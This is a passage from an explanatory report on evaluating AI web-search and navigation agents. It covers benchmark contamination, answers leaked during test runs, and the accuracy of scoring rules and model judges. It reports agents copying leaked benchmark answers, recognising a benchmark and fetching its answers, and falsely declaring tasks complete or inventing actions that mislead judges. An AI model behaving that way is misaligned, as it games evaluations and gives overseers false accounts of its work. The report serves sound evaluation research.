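Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that a private test set prevents only one, the presence of test questions in the training data. A model may still have read the documents behind a question, learned the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict, or practised on many questions with the same pattern. It may also find leaked answers during the run.

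Practice on a benchmark's question pattern is the hardest of these to judge. In *Bathys*, for example, Chen and colleagues train their agents on inverted questions like those in BrowseComp. This may well teach the agents to search better, so whether it counts as contamination depends on what the score is meant to measure.

### How much of BrowseComp models already know

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) used three tests to check whether search agents discover answers or mainly confirm guesses they have already formed.

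The researchers first tested models without tools on four question sets: BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA (tasks for general AI assistants) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult academic questions). Each model had four attempts per question, and one correct attempt was enough (pass@4). The average score across all models and sets was 38.9%. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp, which was unusually high. The next-highest of the six models' closed-book scores reported in the study's second test was 25.5%.

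Pass@4 is a generous measure. A model could score 44.5% with an average accuracy of only 11% if it answered each of those questions correctly once in four attempts. Pass@4 is still a reasonable way to look for hidden knowledge, because an agent that thinks of four candidate answers can check all of them in a single search session.

Two models can also reach similar scores with search even if search helps one much more than the other. Search raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points to 73.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%. Someone who saw only the scores with search would think the two models search about equally well.

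For the second test, the researchers used the fixed document collection of BrowseComp-Plus. They removed every document that supported a correct answer and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. The agents could search as usual, but nothing they found could confirm the right answer. All six models did worse than they had with no search at all:

| Model | Closed-book (pass@4) | Search with the evidence removed (pass@4) |
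|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The third test traced where the agents' search queries came from, this time with the evidence available. A query counted as the model's own if its key information had first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were its own, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. After a search returned a document that supported the answer, the agents used its evidence within the next three rounds in only 24.7% to 32.2% of cases, depending on the model.

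The researchers call this pattern "Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence". In their view, agents produce hypotheses from memory and use the web mainly to confirm them. This works on older benchmarks, where some of the facts were in the model's training data, but fails when the answer was not.

### Are guesses a problem?

A good researcher also starts from guesses. Someone looking for Varga might sensibly think of three vets who became novelists and search for each one. Starting from a guess is a problem only if the searcher keeps it when the evidence is against it, and the origin of a query doesn't show whether that happened. The study does report that agents often just reworded a query after a failed search, which is a more worrying sign.

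The classification of queries may also overstate the role of memory. Suppose an agent reads that Varga spent summers in the Hebrides and then searches for the population of Canna, a small island there. If no page had mentioned Canna, the query would count as the model's own, even though a page prompted it.

The low use of evidence is harder to dismiss, because it fits *ArcticSwarm*'s finding that agents often came across the right answer and still gave a wrong one. However, some of the unused documents may have repeated a clue the agent had already confirmed.

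The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% has at least two explanations besides dependence on memory. One is that with only BrowseComp-Plus's distractors left, the agents saw many plausible wrong candidates and no support for the right one, which could mislead a careful person too.

The other is that the prompts gave different instructions. The closed-book prompt asked models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt asked them to cross-check sources and avoid "unsupported speculation". An agent that found no support and declined to name anyone would have followed its instructions and scored zero.

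It can also be reasonable to abandon a correct guess in this situation. Suppose an agent is 40% confident in a candidate and expects to find supporting pages 80% of the time if the candidate is right, and never if it is wrong. If it finds none, its confidence should fall to

(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6) ≈ 12%.

The agent isn't told that someone has removed the evidence. It would still do better to give its 12% guess than no answer, but only if the instructions allowed guessing.

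The drop in score is slight evidence against the researchers' interpretation. An agent that trusted its memory above all would have kept its first answer and scored about as well as it did closed-book. These agents gave up many correct answers, so the search results clearly influenced them. A better experiment would use the same instructions in both conditions and count refusals separately from wrong answers. It would also compare search engines that return nothing, irrelevant pages, or misleading pages.

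The closed-book results show that models can often answer a BrowseComp question before they search, and those results don't depend on any of the above.

### Questions about the last 90 days

To fix this, the researchers wrote questions that no current model could answer from memory. Each of LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions has at least one clue that depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set. The facts come from six regularly updated databases covering news, films and television, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes.

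Even when an event is recent, a model may quickly learn about it through later training if it is a major one, so the researchers scored each event for obscurity and dropped the well-known ones. In the film database, for instance, they favoured films with few votes and no box-office revenue. They also removed facts that might soon change, such as league standings.

Paid annotators then wrote the questions. To qualify, each had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions and spend at least two hours on a question before giving up on it. One annotator started from the database entry for an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026. The question describes the film by its themes and its two production companies, one of which is named after a budgeting method from the 1970s.

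Other people checked every question in three ways:

- **Uniqueness.** Four models with search tools attempted the question eight times each, and the checkers tested every alternative answer against the clues.
- **Difficulty.** Three people tried to solve the question, and the team dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.
- **Recency.** The checkers looked for older pages that could replace the recent evidence, and dropped the question if they could replace all of it.

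Three people carried out each check independently, and a fourth compared their results.

Without tools, all 11 models tested scored below 2%. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, averaged over four attempts. These are some of the results:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
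| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

The researchers describe the fall as roughly 25 to 40 points, but their full results show a range of 13.8 to 35.8. They attribute it to the loss of memorised knowledge, and their best evidence is that the new questions don't seem to be harder for people. A separate group of annotators solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time.

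If memory explained most of the fall, the models that had memorized the most should have lost the most points. The results only weakly support this. MiniMax M2.5 had almost twice the closed-book score of GLM 5.1 but lost slightly fewer points. Closed-book scores may miss some useful memorized information, such as which candidates are worth checking, but other causes probably contributed too.

One possible cause is the search engine. All the agents used the same one, which may cover obscure recent pages poorly, and the researchers acknowledge that another index could give different results. Another possible cause is leakage. BrowseComp had been public for about a year, so agents may have found some of its answers online, whereas LiveBrowseComp's answers were new. Leakage could also explain why agents finished a cluster of BrowseComp questions in very few steps, and why that cluster largely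 disappeared on LiveBrowseComp. The researchers take those short runs as a sign that the agents were confirming answers they already suspected, but an agent that found a published answer could also finish quickly.

The order of the models also changed less than the study's abstract suggests. The rank correlation was 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp and 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, where 1 would mean an identical order. BrowseComp therefore still gives a fair idea of how models will rank on new questions, though it greatly overstates their scores.

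Memory may still help on LiveBrowseComp, because only one clue has to be recent. One published example links a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 to a much older one in another program, and the answer is the older one's year. A model that remembered the older vulnerability could skip part of the search.

The more serious limit is that the questions age as new models are trained on more recent data. Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, about nine months after its public training data ended in May 2025, the cutoff given in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). With a similar delay, questions about early 2026 would stay out of new models' training data until around the end of the year. The delay differs between models, so the safest check is to repeat the closed-book test with every new model. Once the score rises well above 2%, the set no longer measures search separately from memory.

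### Answers found while browsing

Closed-book tests can't detect answers that an agent finds online during the test. To find such cases, Han and colleagues logged every page retrieved by three search agents from the company Perplexity and looked for copies of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. In one case, an agent compared its own calculation with the published answer and chose the published one.

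Comparing scores on the affected questions with scores on the rest is an unreliable way to measure the effect of leaks, because the affected questions may be easier or harder than average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this comparison showed no benefit from leaked answers. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the affected questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, and one agent's results on GPQA now also showed an effect. If 3.4% of a benchmark's questions had leaked answers, a fall of that size would lower the overall score by at most half a point.

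Blocking a site reveals only the leaks on that site. Han and colleagues also limited the agents to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, were lower than with unrestricted search. This suggests that later pages had helped, perhaps because they copied or discussed the questions. The filter was imperfect because some pages lack dates. A tester could use the same method for BrowseComp, because its questions rely on facts from before its release.

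Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied leaks in more detail, using six sets of medical questions. They separated three cases. They matched addresses to find searches that only returned a suspicious address, such as a dataset site. To find pages that contained the question's text or context, they measured the longest stretch of text that a page shared with the question. They used a language model to judge whether a page also contained the answer. On one question set, people checked the model's verdicts and found that it had caught 83.3% of these leaks with no false alarms.

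Only the pages that contained answers consistently helped. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the main agent had the right answer in 7.7% of cases at the step when it retrieved such a page and in 89.7% one step later. A suspicious address alone had no such effect, so a test that counts every visit to a dataset site as cheating would exaggerate the problem.

The study's headline figure, that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, also needs careful interpretation. It comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam and matches the difference between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions without a suspicious address (20.8%). Those questions may differ in difficulty from the full set. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions and got all three right. If it had failed all three without the leaks, its score would have fallen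 by two points.

A high rate of leakage can also have little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search, but it could already answer 97% of the questions correctly without it.

Restricting an agent to trusted sources may prevent leaks on some benchmarks but not others. An agent called Valyu, which seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, Wang and colleagues measured a leakage rate of 78%. Deep-search tests, however, are usually meant to test whether an agent can find the source article, so it makes more sense to count a page as a leak only if it presents the benchmark question with its answer.

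### Blocking, reviewing and rerunning

The simplest protection is a blocklist, a list of addresses that the harness will not search or open. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used 27 patterns covering all of Hugging Face, several study-help sites, the benchmark's own paper, and individual discussions on forums and social media. Blocking whole sites catches leaked answers that blocking single pages would miss, but it may also remove legitimate sources.

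Blocklists also go out of date. MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, came with a list of pages to block so that the questions would stay out of training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that this list caught only 1.5% of the contaminated cases in the study. Blocking every site on the list, rather than just the listed pages, caught 21%.

The harness can also compare each retrieved page with the question and withhold any page that shares a long stretch of text with it. This should suit inverted questions, because an ordinary page about Varga is unlikely to repeat the question's indirect wording. But the filter will miss translations and paraphrases of the question, so Han and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of filter.

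Reviewing transcripts afterwards can catch leaks that the filters missed. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had a Claude model read every transcript and flag those in which the agent seemed to have found an answer from the benchmark. People then read the flagged transcripts, and answers in confirmed cases were marked wrong.

In March 2026, an improved detection system flagged 11 "unintended solutions" by the multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions. Anthropic extended the blocklist and reran the 11 questions without the leaks. Claude again answered 8 of them correctly but missed the other 3, so Anthropic lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

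If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have been about 85.94%. It did use that rule for the best single-agent version, where it flagged 3 more answers and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Rerunning the questions without the leak directly measures what the agent can do. Marking the answers wrong takes less work but tends to understate the agent's ability, because some of them would have been right without the leak.

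For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic again flagged 11 multi-agent answers, but the system got only 5 of them right on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. With so few cases, the difference between 8 and 5 correct answers may be chance.

These corrections are small, though they account only for leaks that Anthropic detected. They are far too small to explain the gap between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, at least for a developer that already blocks known leaks. A tester who takes no precautions could see a larger effect.

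A model has also recognised the benchmark during a test and obtained its answers. Angulo and colleagues don't count telling an agent not to look for answers as a safeguard, since the agent may disobey.

They also argue that the makers of a benchmark can't certify it as free of leaks found while browsing, because these leaks depend on the agent, the harness and the date, so whoever runs the test has to report the safeguards with each score. They reviewed 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, and 21 of these described tests in which the model had some way to obtain answers during the run. Only one of the 21 fully reported its safeguards. The exact share is uncertain because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed about whether the question of safeguards applied.

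Angulo and colleagues' reporting form lets testers answer "unknown" if they give a reason. Outside testers will often need to give that answer about training data, because they can't inspect it. They have less excuse for answering "unknown" about leaks during the run, because they can usually read the trajectories from their own runs.

### What private and refreshed questions cost

Withholding the questions makes copying harder, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Researchers found the wrong and ambiguous answers in BrowseComp-Plus because they could read the questions and evidence. With a private set, readers have to trust its owner to look for and correct such errors. Private sets also tend to be less popular, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, so fewer models have comparable scores.

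Access controls only partly protect a test set. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face require permission to open, but the leaks that Han and colleagues found came from people who had uploaded their own copies. Even if nobody copies a set, running the test sends its questions to the company that hosts the model and parts of them to search engines.

Publishing trajectories creates a similar conflict. Han and colleagues recommend releasing complete trajectories for open-source agents so that others can look for leaks, but they warn that shared search logs can spread the benchmark's contents. A tester could give the full logs to a few independent reviewers and publish the logs once the questions are no longer in use.

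Refreshed sets can be more open, because testers can publish the old questions and answers once new ones replace them. But one agent's score on a spring set isn't directly comparable with another's on the autumn set. Testers can run several agents on both sets to see whether the difficulty has changed, as long as the older agents are still available. They can also measure how many questions people solve, as LiveBrowseComp did.

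New questions also take a lot of human work. In LiveBrowseComp's difficulty check, three people tried each of the 335 questions that made it into the set. If they all used the full 30 minutes, the check took about 500 hours and cost about $4,800 at the reported rate of $9.60 an hour. This leaves out writing the questions, the other checks and the questions that failed. The researchers acknowledge that the method is difficult to scale.

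Angulo and colleagues suggest publishing the procedure for generating questions, so anyone can make a new set without relying on the original owner. This works best when software writes the questions. LiveBrowseComp's data sources, filters and checking rules are public, but another team would still need skilled annotators and might write easier or harder questions. The current set is also on Hugging Face, so anyone who uses it with a live search engine should block that copy and watch for others.

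## Deciding whether a navigation task was completed

For a deep-search question, the grader has a reference answer. Many navigation tasks instead end in a booking or a changed setting, and the tester has to work out from the site, or from a record of the attempt, whether the agent did what the user wanted. Any method of judging this can have a false positive rate, the share of failed attempts it marks as successes, and a false negative rate, the share of successful attempts it marks as failures. Either kind of error can shift a benchmark score by 20 points or more.

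### Six scoring methods on one task

Suppose again that an agent must reserve the large-print edition of *Middlemarch* for pick-up at Northgate and then report the user's place in the queue, which is 3.

The simplest check compares the agent's final message with a stored answer. It may require the two to be identical, or only require the message to contain the stored answer (substring matching). A page check tests the address of the page where the agent stopped, or one element of that page. A state check searches the site's database for the change the task should have made, such as a new hold.

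An event log is the site's record of each meaningful action during the attempt, such as "hold placed, large print, Northgate". The tester lists the events that the log must contain. In human review, a person goes through the screenshots and actions. A judge is a language model that does the same job.

| Method | Failed attempt that might pass | Successful attempt that might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | The agent never places the hold and replies "13 people are waiting", which contains a 3 | The agent replies "You're third in the queue" |
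| Final page | The agent stops on the user's list of holds, which shows an old hold for the same novel | The agent places the hold and then returns to the home page |
| Stored state | The agent places the hold but also cancels another one | The library has two large-print editions, and the agent picks the one that the task's author overlooked |
| Event log | The agent places the hold and then cancels it | The agent places the hold at the central library and then moves it to Northgate, which the site logs as a different event |
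| Human review | The reviewer doesn't notice that the record is for the standard edition | The reviewer misses a confirmation message that appears in only one screenshot |
| Judge | The agent announces that it has placed the hold, although its last click did nothing | The judge insists on a confirmation number that the user never asked for |

A better check can prevent some of these errors. For example, comparing all of the user's holds before and after the attempt would reveal the cancelled hold. REAL makes this kind of comparison with the data on its replica sites.

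WebArena has a page check that penalises sensible behaviour. One group of its shopping tasks tells the agent to use the contact form to draft an email asking the shop owner for a coupon, and the check reads the text in the form. *AgentOccam* (2024) reports that capable agents send the message unless told not to. Sending it empties the form, so they fail. The failure is partly due to the wording of the task, since "draft" leaves open whether to send the message.

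Andreux and colleagues report that changes left over from earlier runs are a problem on WebArena. Such changes can also make a state check give the wrong result. For example, if one agent placed a hold, the next agent could pass without doing anything.

### How often rules reject a success

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) measured how well benchmarks' own rules for judging success match expert judgment. They collected 1,302 attempts on five benchmarks by agents running on four models. Six experts used the screenshots, actions and reasoning to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. A second expert reviewed one model's WebArena attempts and agreed with the first verdict 89.3% of the time.

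The rules passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails because the rule accepts only the park's name.

The success rates on WebArena show how much this matters:

| Model | Experts | Rules | Judge (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
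| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules lower Claude's score by 24 points but Qwen's by only 4, so Qwen overtakes GPT-4o. Qwen's lead is only three tasks out of about 78, but the difference between its loss and Claude's is harder to dismiss. That difference may come from how the models word their answers, since a model that replies in full sentences will fail exact matches more often than one that gives a bare name.

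The experts' verdicts are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench counts as successes, and the expert rejected 8 of them. In one of the rejected attempts, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. If the original experts were too lenient, the rules missed fewer than 44% of the real successes.

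The accuracy of the verdicts seems to depend on the type of rule. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. It found that 16 had succeeded and another 7 had failed only because the task or its environment was broken, so 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. On WebArena, which often compares text, 5 of 23 supposed failures were successes. In one, the agent had correctly identified which five of a forum's top ten posts recommended a single book. On WorkArena, a set of office tasks whose rules check records in a business database, the audit found no wrong verdicts among 24. These samples are small, but AgentRewardBench found a similar difference. Its experts agreed with every pass that WorkArena's rules gave and 79% of those that WebArena's gave.

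The 5 in 23 (22%) is a share of recorded failures, so it isn't a false negative rate. Suppose the rules pass 40 of an agent's 100 attempts, all correctly, and 22% of the 60 recorded failures are really successes. The rules then miss 13 of 53 successes, or about 25%. If they passed only 20 attempts, the same 22% would mean they missed almost half of the successes.

In a more recent audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a smaller selection from WebArena. All four set-ups had a structured memory, two also had written hints, and the limit was either 15 or 25 steps. People then reviewed every failed run and changed a verdict only if the site's state, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the agent had met the request. They accepted a different answer format or harmless extra text,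 but not a half-completed form or the agent's own note that it had finished.

The review added 9 to 14 successes per set-up, raising success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The best set-up rose from 51 completed tasks to 63 (30.9% to 38.2%). If all the runs the rules accepted were correct, the rules missed 16% to 25% of the successes.

These scoring errors also accounted for most of the apparent harm from allowing the agent more steps. Without hints, it officially completed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 43 with a limit of 25, but after the review the totals were 58 and 57. Gan and colleagues advise against comparing the two limits directly, and they ran each task only once per set-up.

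Because reviewers looked only at failed runs, their corrections could only raise the scores. Any false positives among the accepted runs are still there.

### Repairing the rules

*WebArena-Verified* is a repaired version of the full benchmark, maintained by the software company ServiceNow. The paper *WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 tasks that clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected checks that didn't match the task. The new checks replace substring matching with comparisons that account for the type of value, so they can treat "$1,200" and "1200.00" as the same amount. For tasks that change something on a site, they verify the stored state.

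Agents must also return their answers in a fixed structure with a status code. In an example from ServiceNow, the answer is a list of two airports, and the agent must put each airport's name, state and postcode in separate labelled fields. This should fix the Acadia problem, because the park's name would have its own field.

Replacing substring matching also helps prevent false positives, because an agent can pass a task that only checks for certain text by listing every candidate it found. Andreux and colleagues counted 176 WebArena tasks in which the answer only had to include certain text and 45 that required an exact match. When they reviewed the benchmark, they corrected 71 tasks with label errors, which ranged from typos to contradictions that affected the score.

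The new checks work on the agent's response and a saved record of its network traffic, so users can rescore an old run without starting the sites, as ServiceNow's *webarena verified* guide shows. If someone finds another faulty rule, testers can correct the scores of every agent whose logs they kept.

Checking browser traffic works only if the agent uses a browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested an agent that can call a site's programming interface directly, and those calls don't produce the expected browser events. The researchers kept WebArena-Verified's revised instructions but went back to checking the answer and the final state.

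A strict answer format gives agents another way to fail. In one WebArena-Lite run, the agent found the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport by its fourth step but then wrote its final action in an invalid format. A company that wants to connect the agent to other software may reasonably count that as a failure, but someone who only wants to know whether the agent can use a map would not. It therefore helps to report format errors separately.

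### Accepted runs that succeeded by luck

An agent can also satisfy a correct rule for the wrong reason. Some tasks have no valid result, so the expected answer is "N/A", but an agent that gives up after a failed search may also reply "N/A". *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports WebArena runs that passed this way even though the agent had not finished searching or had run into an error.

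Song and colleagues noticed these lucky answers because their agent learns from its earlier attempts. When it treated every accepted run as a good example, it stored some lucky answers as successful experience and repeated the mistake on later tasks. Its success rate on the five WebArena sites was 1.8% to 8.5% lower than when a judge also checked its reasoning. The largest loss was on the map site, which had the most lucky answers. These losses are indirect evidence of how common lucky answers are, because the judge also supplied diagnoses that the agent could learn from. Song and colleagues don't report the share of lucky answers for the benchmark as a whole.

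Testers can score a dummy agent that answers "N/A" to everything to measure the most points an agent could gain from this trick. To tell whether a correct answer was lucky, they need to know what the agent did before it replied.

### What event logs reveal about agents' claims

For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six imitation sites that log events as they happen. The sites are in Russian and cover activities such as buying groceries, booking hotels and travelling by train. Each of the 152 tasks has a list of events that must appear in the log, 3.4 on average. Buying a train ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg requires seven, including the two cities, the fare and a successful payment. An agent that gets only the fare wrong meets six of the seven conditions but scores zero.

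For most conditions, one matching event anywhere in the log is enough. For quantities, the check uses the last number recorded for an item, because an agent may change the quantity during the task. An agent that needs two cartons of milk fails if the last recorded quantity is three.

The researchers also recorded whether each agent declared that it had finished, which they could then compare with the log:

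| Model and harness | Declared finished | Successful in the log | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenManus | 100% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% | 45.4% |

With the OpenManus harness, GPT-5.6 Luna declared every task finished, although it had failed 41% of them. In OpenHands, the same model made a false declaration on about 3% of tasks. Gemini in OpenHands ended 18 of its 87 successful runs without declaring the task finished. Of the 24 combinations of model and harness, 18 declared more tasks finished than they had completed, and 5 declared fewer. Each combination ran only once, but Luna's 41-point gap between tasks declared finished and tasks completed in OpenManus is too large to be due to chance.

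Agents have also falsely declared success in other tests. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, report that small models end a sizeable share of their failed runs by declaring the task done. In the WebArena-Lite audit, the agent recorded the task as 100% complete in its own notes in 7 of 102 failed runs.

Event logs also have limits. WebPageBench doesn't check the order of events unless the site enforces it. Its conditions specify only what must happen, so an agent that buys the right ticket but also adds an unwanted book to the basket would apparently still pass. Only a site's owner can make it record such a log, so the method can't be used for most tests on live sites.

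### Model judges and WebJudge

On a public site, the tester usually has to rely on people or a language-model judge. The judge is cheaper, but it is given a long series of screenshots and often a confident message from the agent, and either can mislead it.

WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not a list of the agent's actions. Xue and colleagues found that agents often claimed in their final answers that things had happened when they had not, and that these claims frequently led the judge to pass failed attempts.

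The 12 judges tested in AgentRewardBench made similar mistakes. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had the right product, and the judge accepted this claim. Another agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It stopped after putting the cereal in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. At least 30% of the attempts that each judge passed were failures according to the experts.

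Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to rely less on what agents say. It first uses a model to list the key points of the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. The model then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps the screenshots rated above a threshold. Finally, it decides whether the agent succeeded, using the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, but not the agent's final answer.

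To test WebJudge, at least two people labelled each attempt by six agents on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with the human verdict in 85.7% of cases on average, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. It also performed better on long attempts, where WebVoyager's judge must process too many screenshots at once.

The model WebJudge uses has a large effect on the score. People judged that OpenAI's Operator had completed 61.3% of the tasks, while WebJudge's estimate was 58.3% with o4-mini and 71.8% with GPT-4o. Two testers using WebJudge with different models could therefore report scores 13.5 points apart for the same runs.

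An evaluation that ignores the final answer can also miss failures. If an agent finds the right opening hours but tells the user the wrong ones, every screenshot and action can look correct.

### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier does read the final answer, but it checks each claim against the screenshots. One of their examples is to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and then buy it on Amazon. The procedure is as follows:

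1. **Write a rubric.** A model turns the task into separate criteria with points, before it sees what the agent did. Here they are identifying the face wash, finding it on Amazon, and going through the purchase up to the final commitment.
2. **Choose screenshots for each criterion.** The model rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each. The magazine article provides the evidence for the first criterion, and the checkout page for the last.
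3. **Score each criterion twice.** The model first uses only the agent's actions and text, and then adds the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal an invented claim. If the agent and the screenshots disagree, the screenshots count.
4. **Look for side effects.** One agent had only to compare delivery options for a car part, but also put the part in the basket. No rubric can list every such mistake in advance, so the model makes a separate pass through the attempt.
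5. **Decide the outcome.** The model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The process score is the number of rubric points earned divided by the number available. It is separate from the outcome, so an agent that reports being stopped by a login page can fail on the outcome and still get full marks for the process. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, the price of a window seat doesn't count if there is no flight.

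Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement during development to better rubrics. One task, for example, was to find a music event in Nashville and some songs by its performers. An early rubric also required ticket details and web links that the user hadn't asked for, so an agent that had done the task scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Under the improved rubric, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

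The method needs many model calls. A typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65.

To compare judges, Rosset and colleagues released CUAVerifierBench, a set of attempts with human verdicts on both process and outcome. It has 140 attempts that their own annotators labelled and 106 labelled by annotators from an outside company, Browserbase. The error rates for outcomes were:

| Judge and model | False positives, in-house / outside | False negatives, in-house / outside |
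|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed attempt, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. Giving the older judges a newer model removed many of their false positives but made them reject more successes. On the in-house set, the Universal Verifier still had fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than either upgraded judge, so its design seems to help. On the outside set, it had fewer false positives but more false negatives.

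All these figures come from the verifier's developers. They compared successive versions with the in-house labels during development, so the verifier may fit those labels unusually well. On the outside set, the annotators first gave their own verdicts, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasons and could revise them. The table uses the verdicts they gave afterwards. The annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. The verifier had rejected 62% of the attempts that the annotators initially considered successful.

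Many of the annotators' changes were probably right. One annotator had passed an agent that was looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911, and the verifier identified a cheaper one in the same search results. But annotators may also defer to a detailed explanation, and they never saw the other judges' reasons, so the verifier's advantage over those judges may be smaller than the table suggests. Its low false positive rate doesn't depend on the changes, since it was already 5% before the annotators saw its verdict. All 246 attempts were also by a single small agent, Fara-7B, from Microsoft, where most of the researchers work.

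### Why a judge can agree with people and still pass many failures

Agreement is the share of all attempts on which the judge and people give the same verdict, while the false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge passes. If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 tasks, a judge that passes every attempt agrees with people 90% of the time but has a false positive rate of 100%.

Real results show a milder version of this. WebJudge, using GPT-4o, matched human judgments on 81.8% of Operator's attempts and disagreed on the other 18.2%. It passed 71.8% of attempts, while people passed 61.3%. Wrong passes therefore exceeded wrong failures by 10.5 points, so 14.35% of attempts were wrong passes and 3.85% were wrong failures. People judged only 38.7% of attempts to be failures, so WebJudge's false positive rate was 14.35 ÷ 38.7, or about 37%.

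The same calculation for WebJudge with o4-mini gives false positive rates of 5% to 17%, depending on the agent. Rosset and colleagues measured 22% and 40% for the same judge and model. Much of this difference may come from what the annotators looked at. Xue and colleagues' annotators worked from the task, the actions and the screenshots. Rosset and colleagues' annotators also failed agents for giving users false information, which WebJudge cannot detect because it doesn't read the final answer. A judge's error rate therefore depends on the agent and the definition of success.

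### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If the error rates are known, the score that a judge will report is

observed score = true score × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true score) × false positive rate.

Suppose an agent completes 30% of its tasks and the judge misses 10% of successes. In every 100 attempts, the judge passes 27 of the 30 successes. If its false positive rate is 22%, it also passes 15.4 of the 70 failures, for an observed score of 42.4%. If its false positive rate is 45%, it passes 31.5 of the failures, and the observed score is 58.5%, nearly twice the true one.

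False positives also shrink the measured gap between agents. If 10% of successes are still missed, a true gap of 10 points between two agents is measured as 6.8 points at a false positive rate of 22%, and as 4.5 points at 45%.

Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

true score = (observed score − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate).

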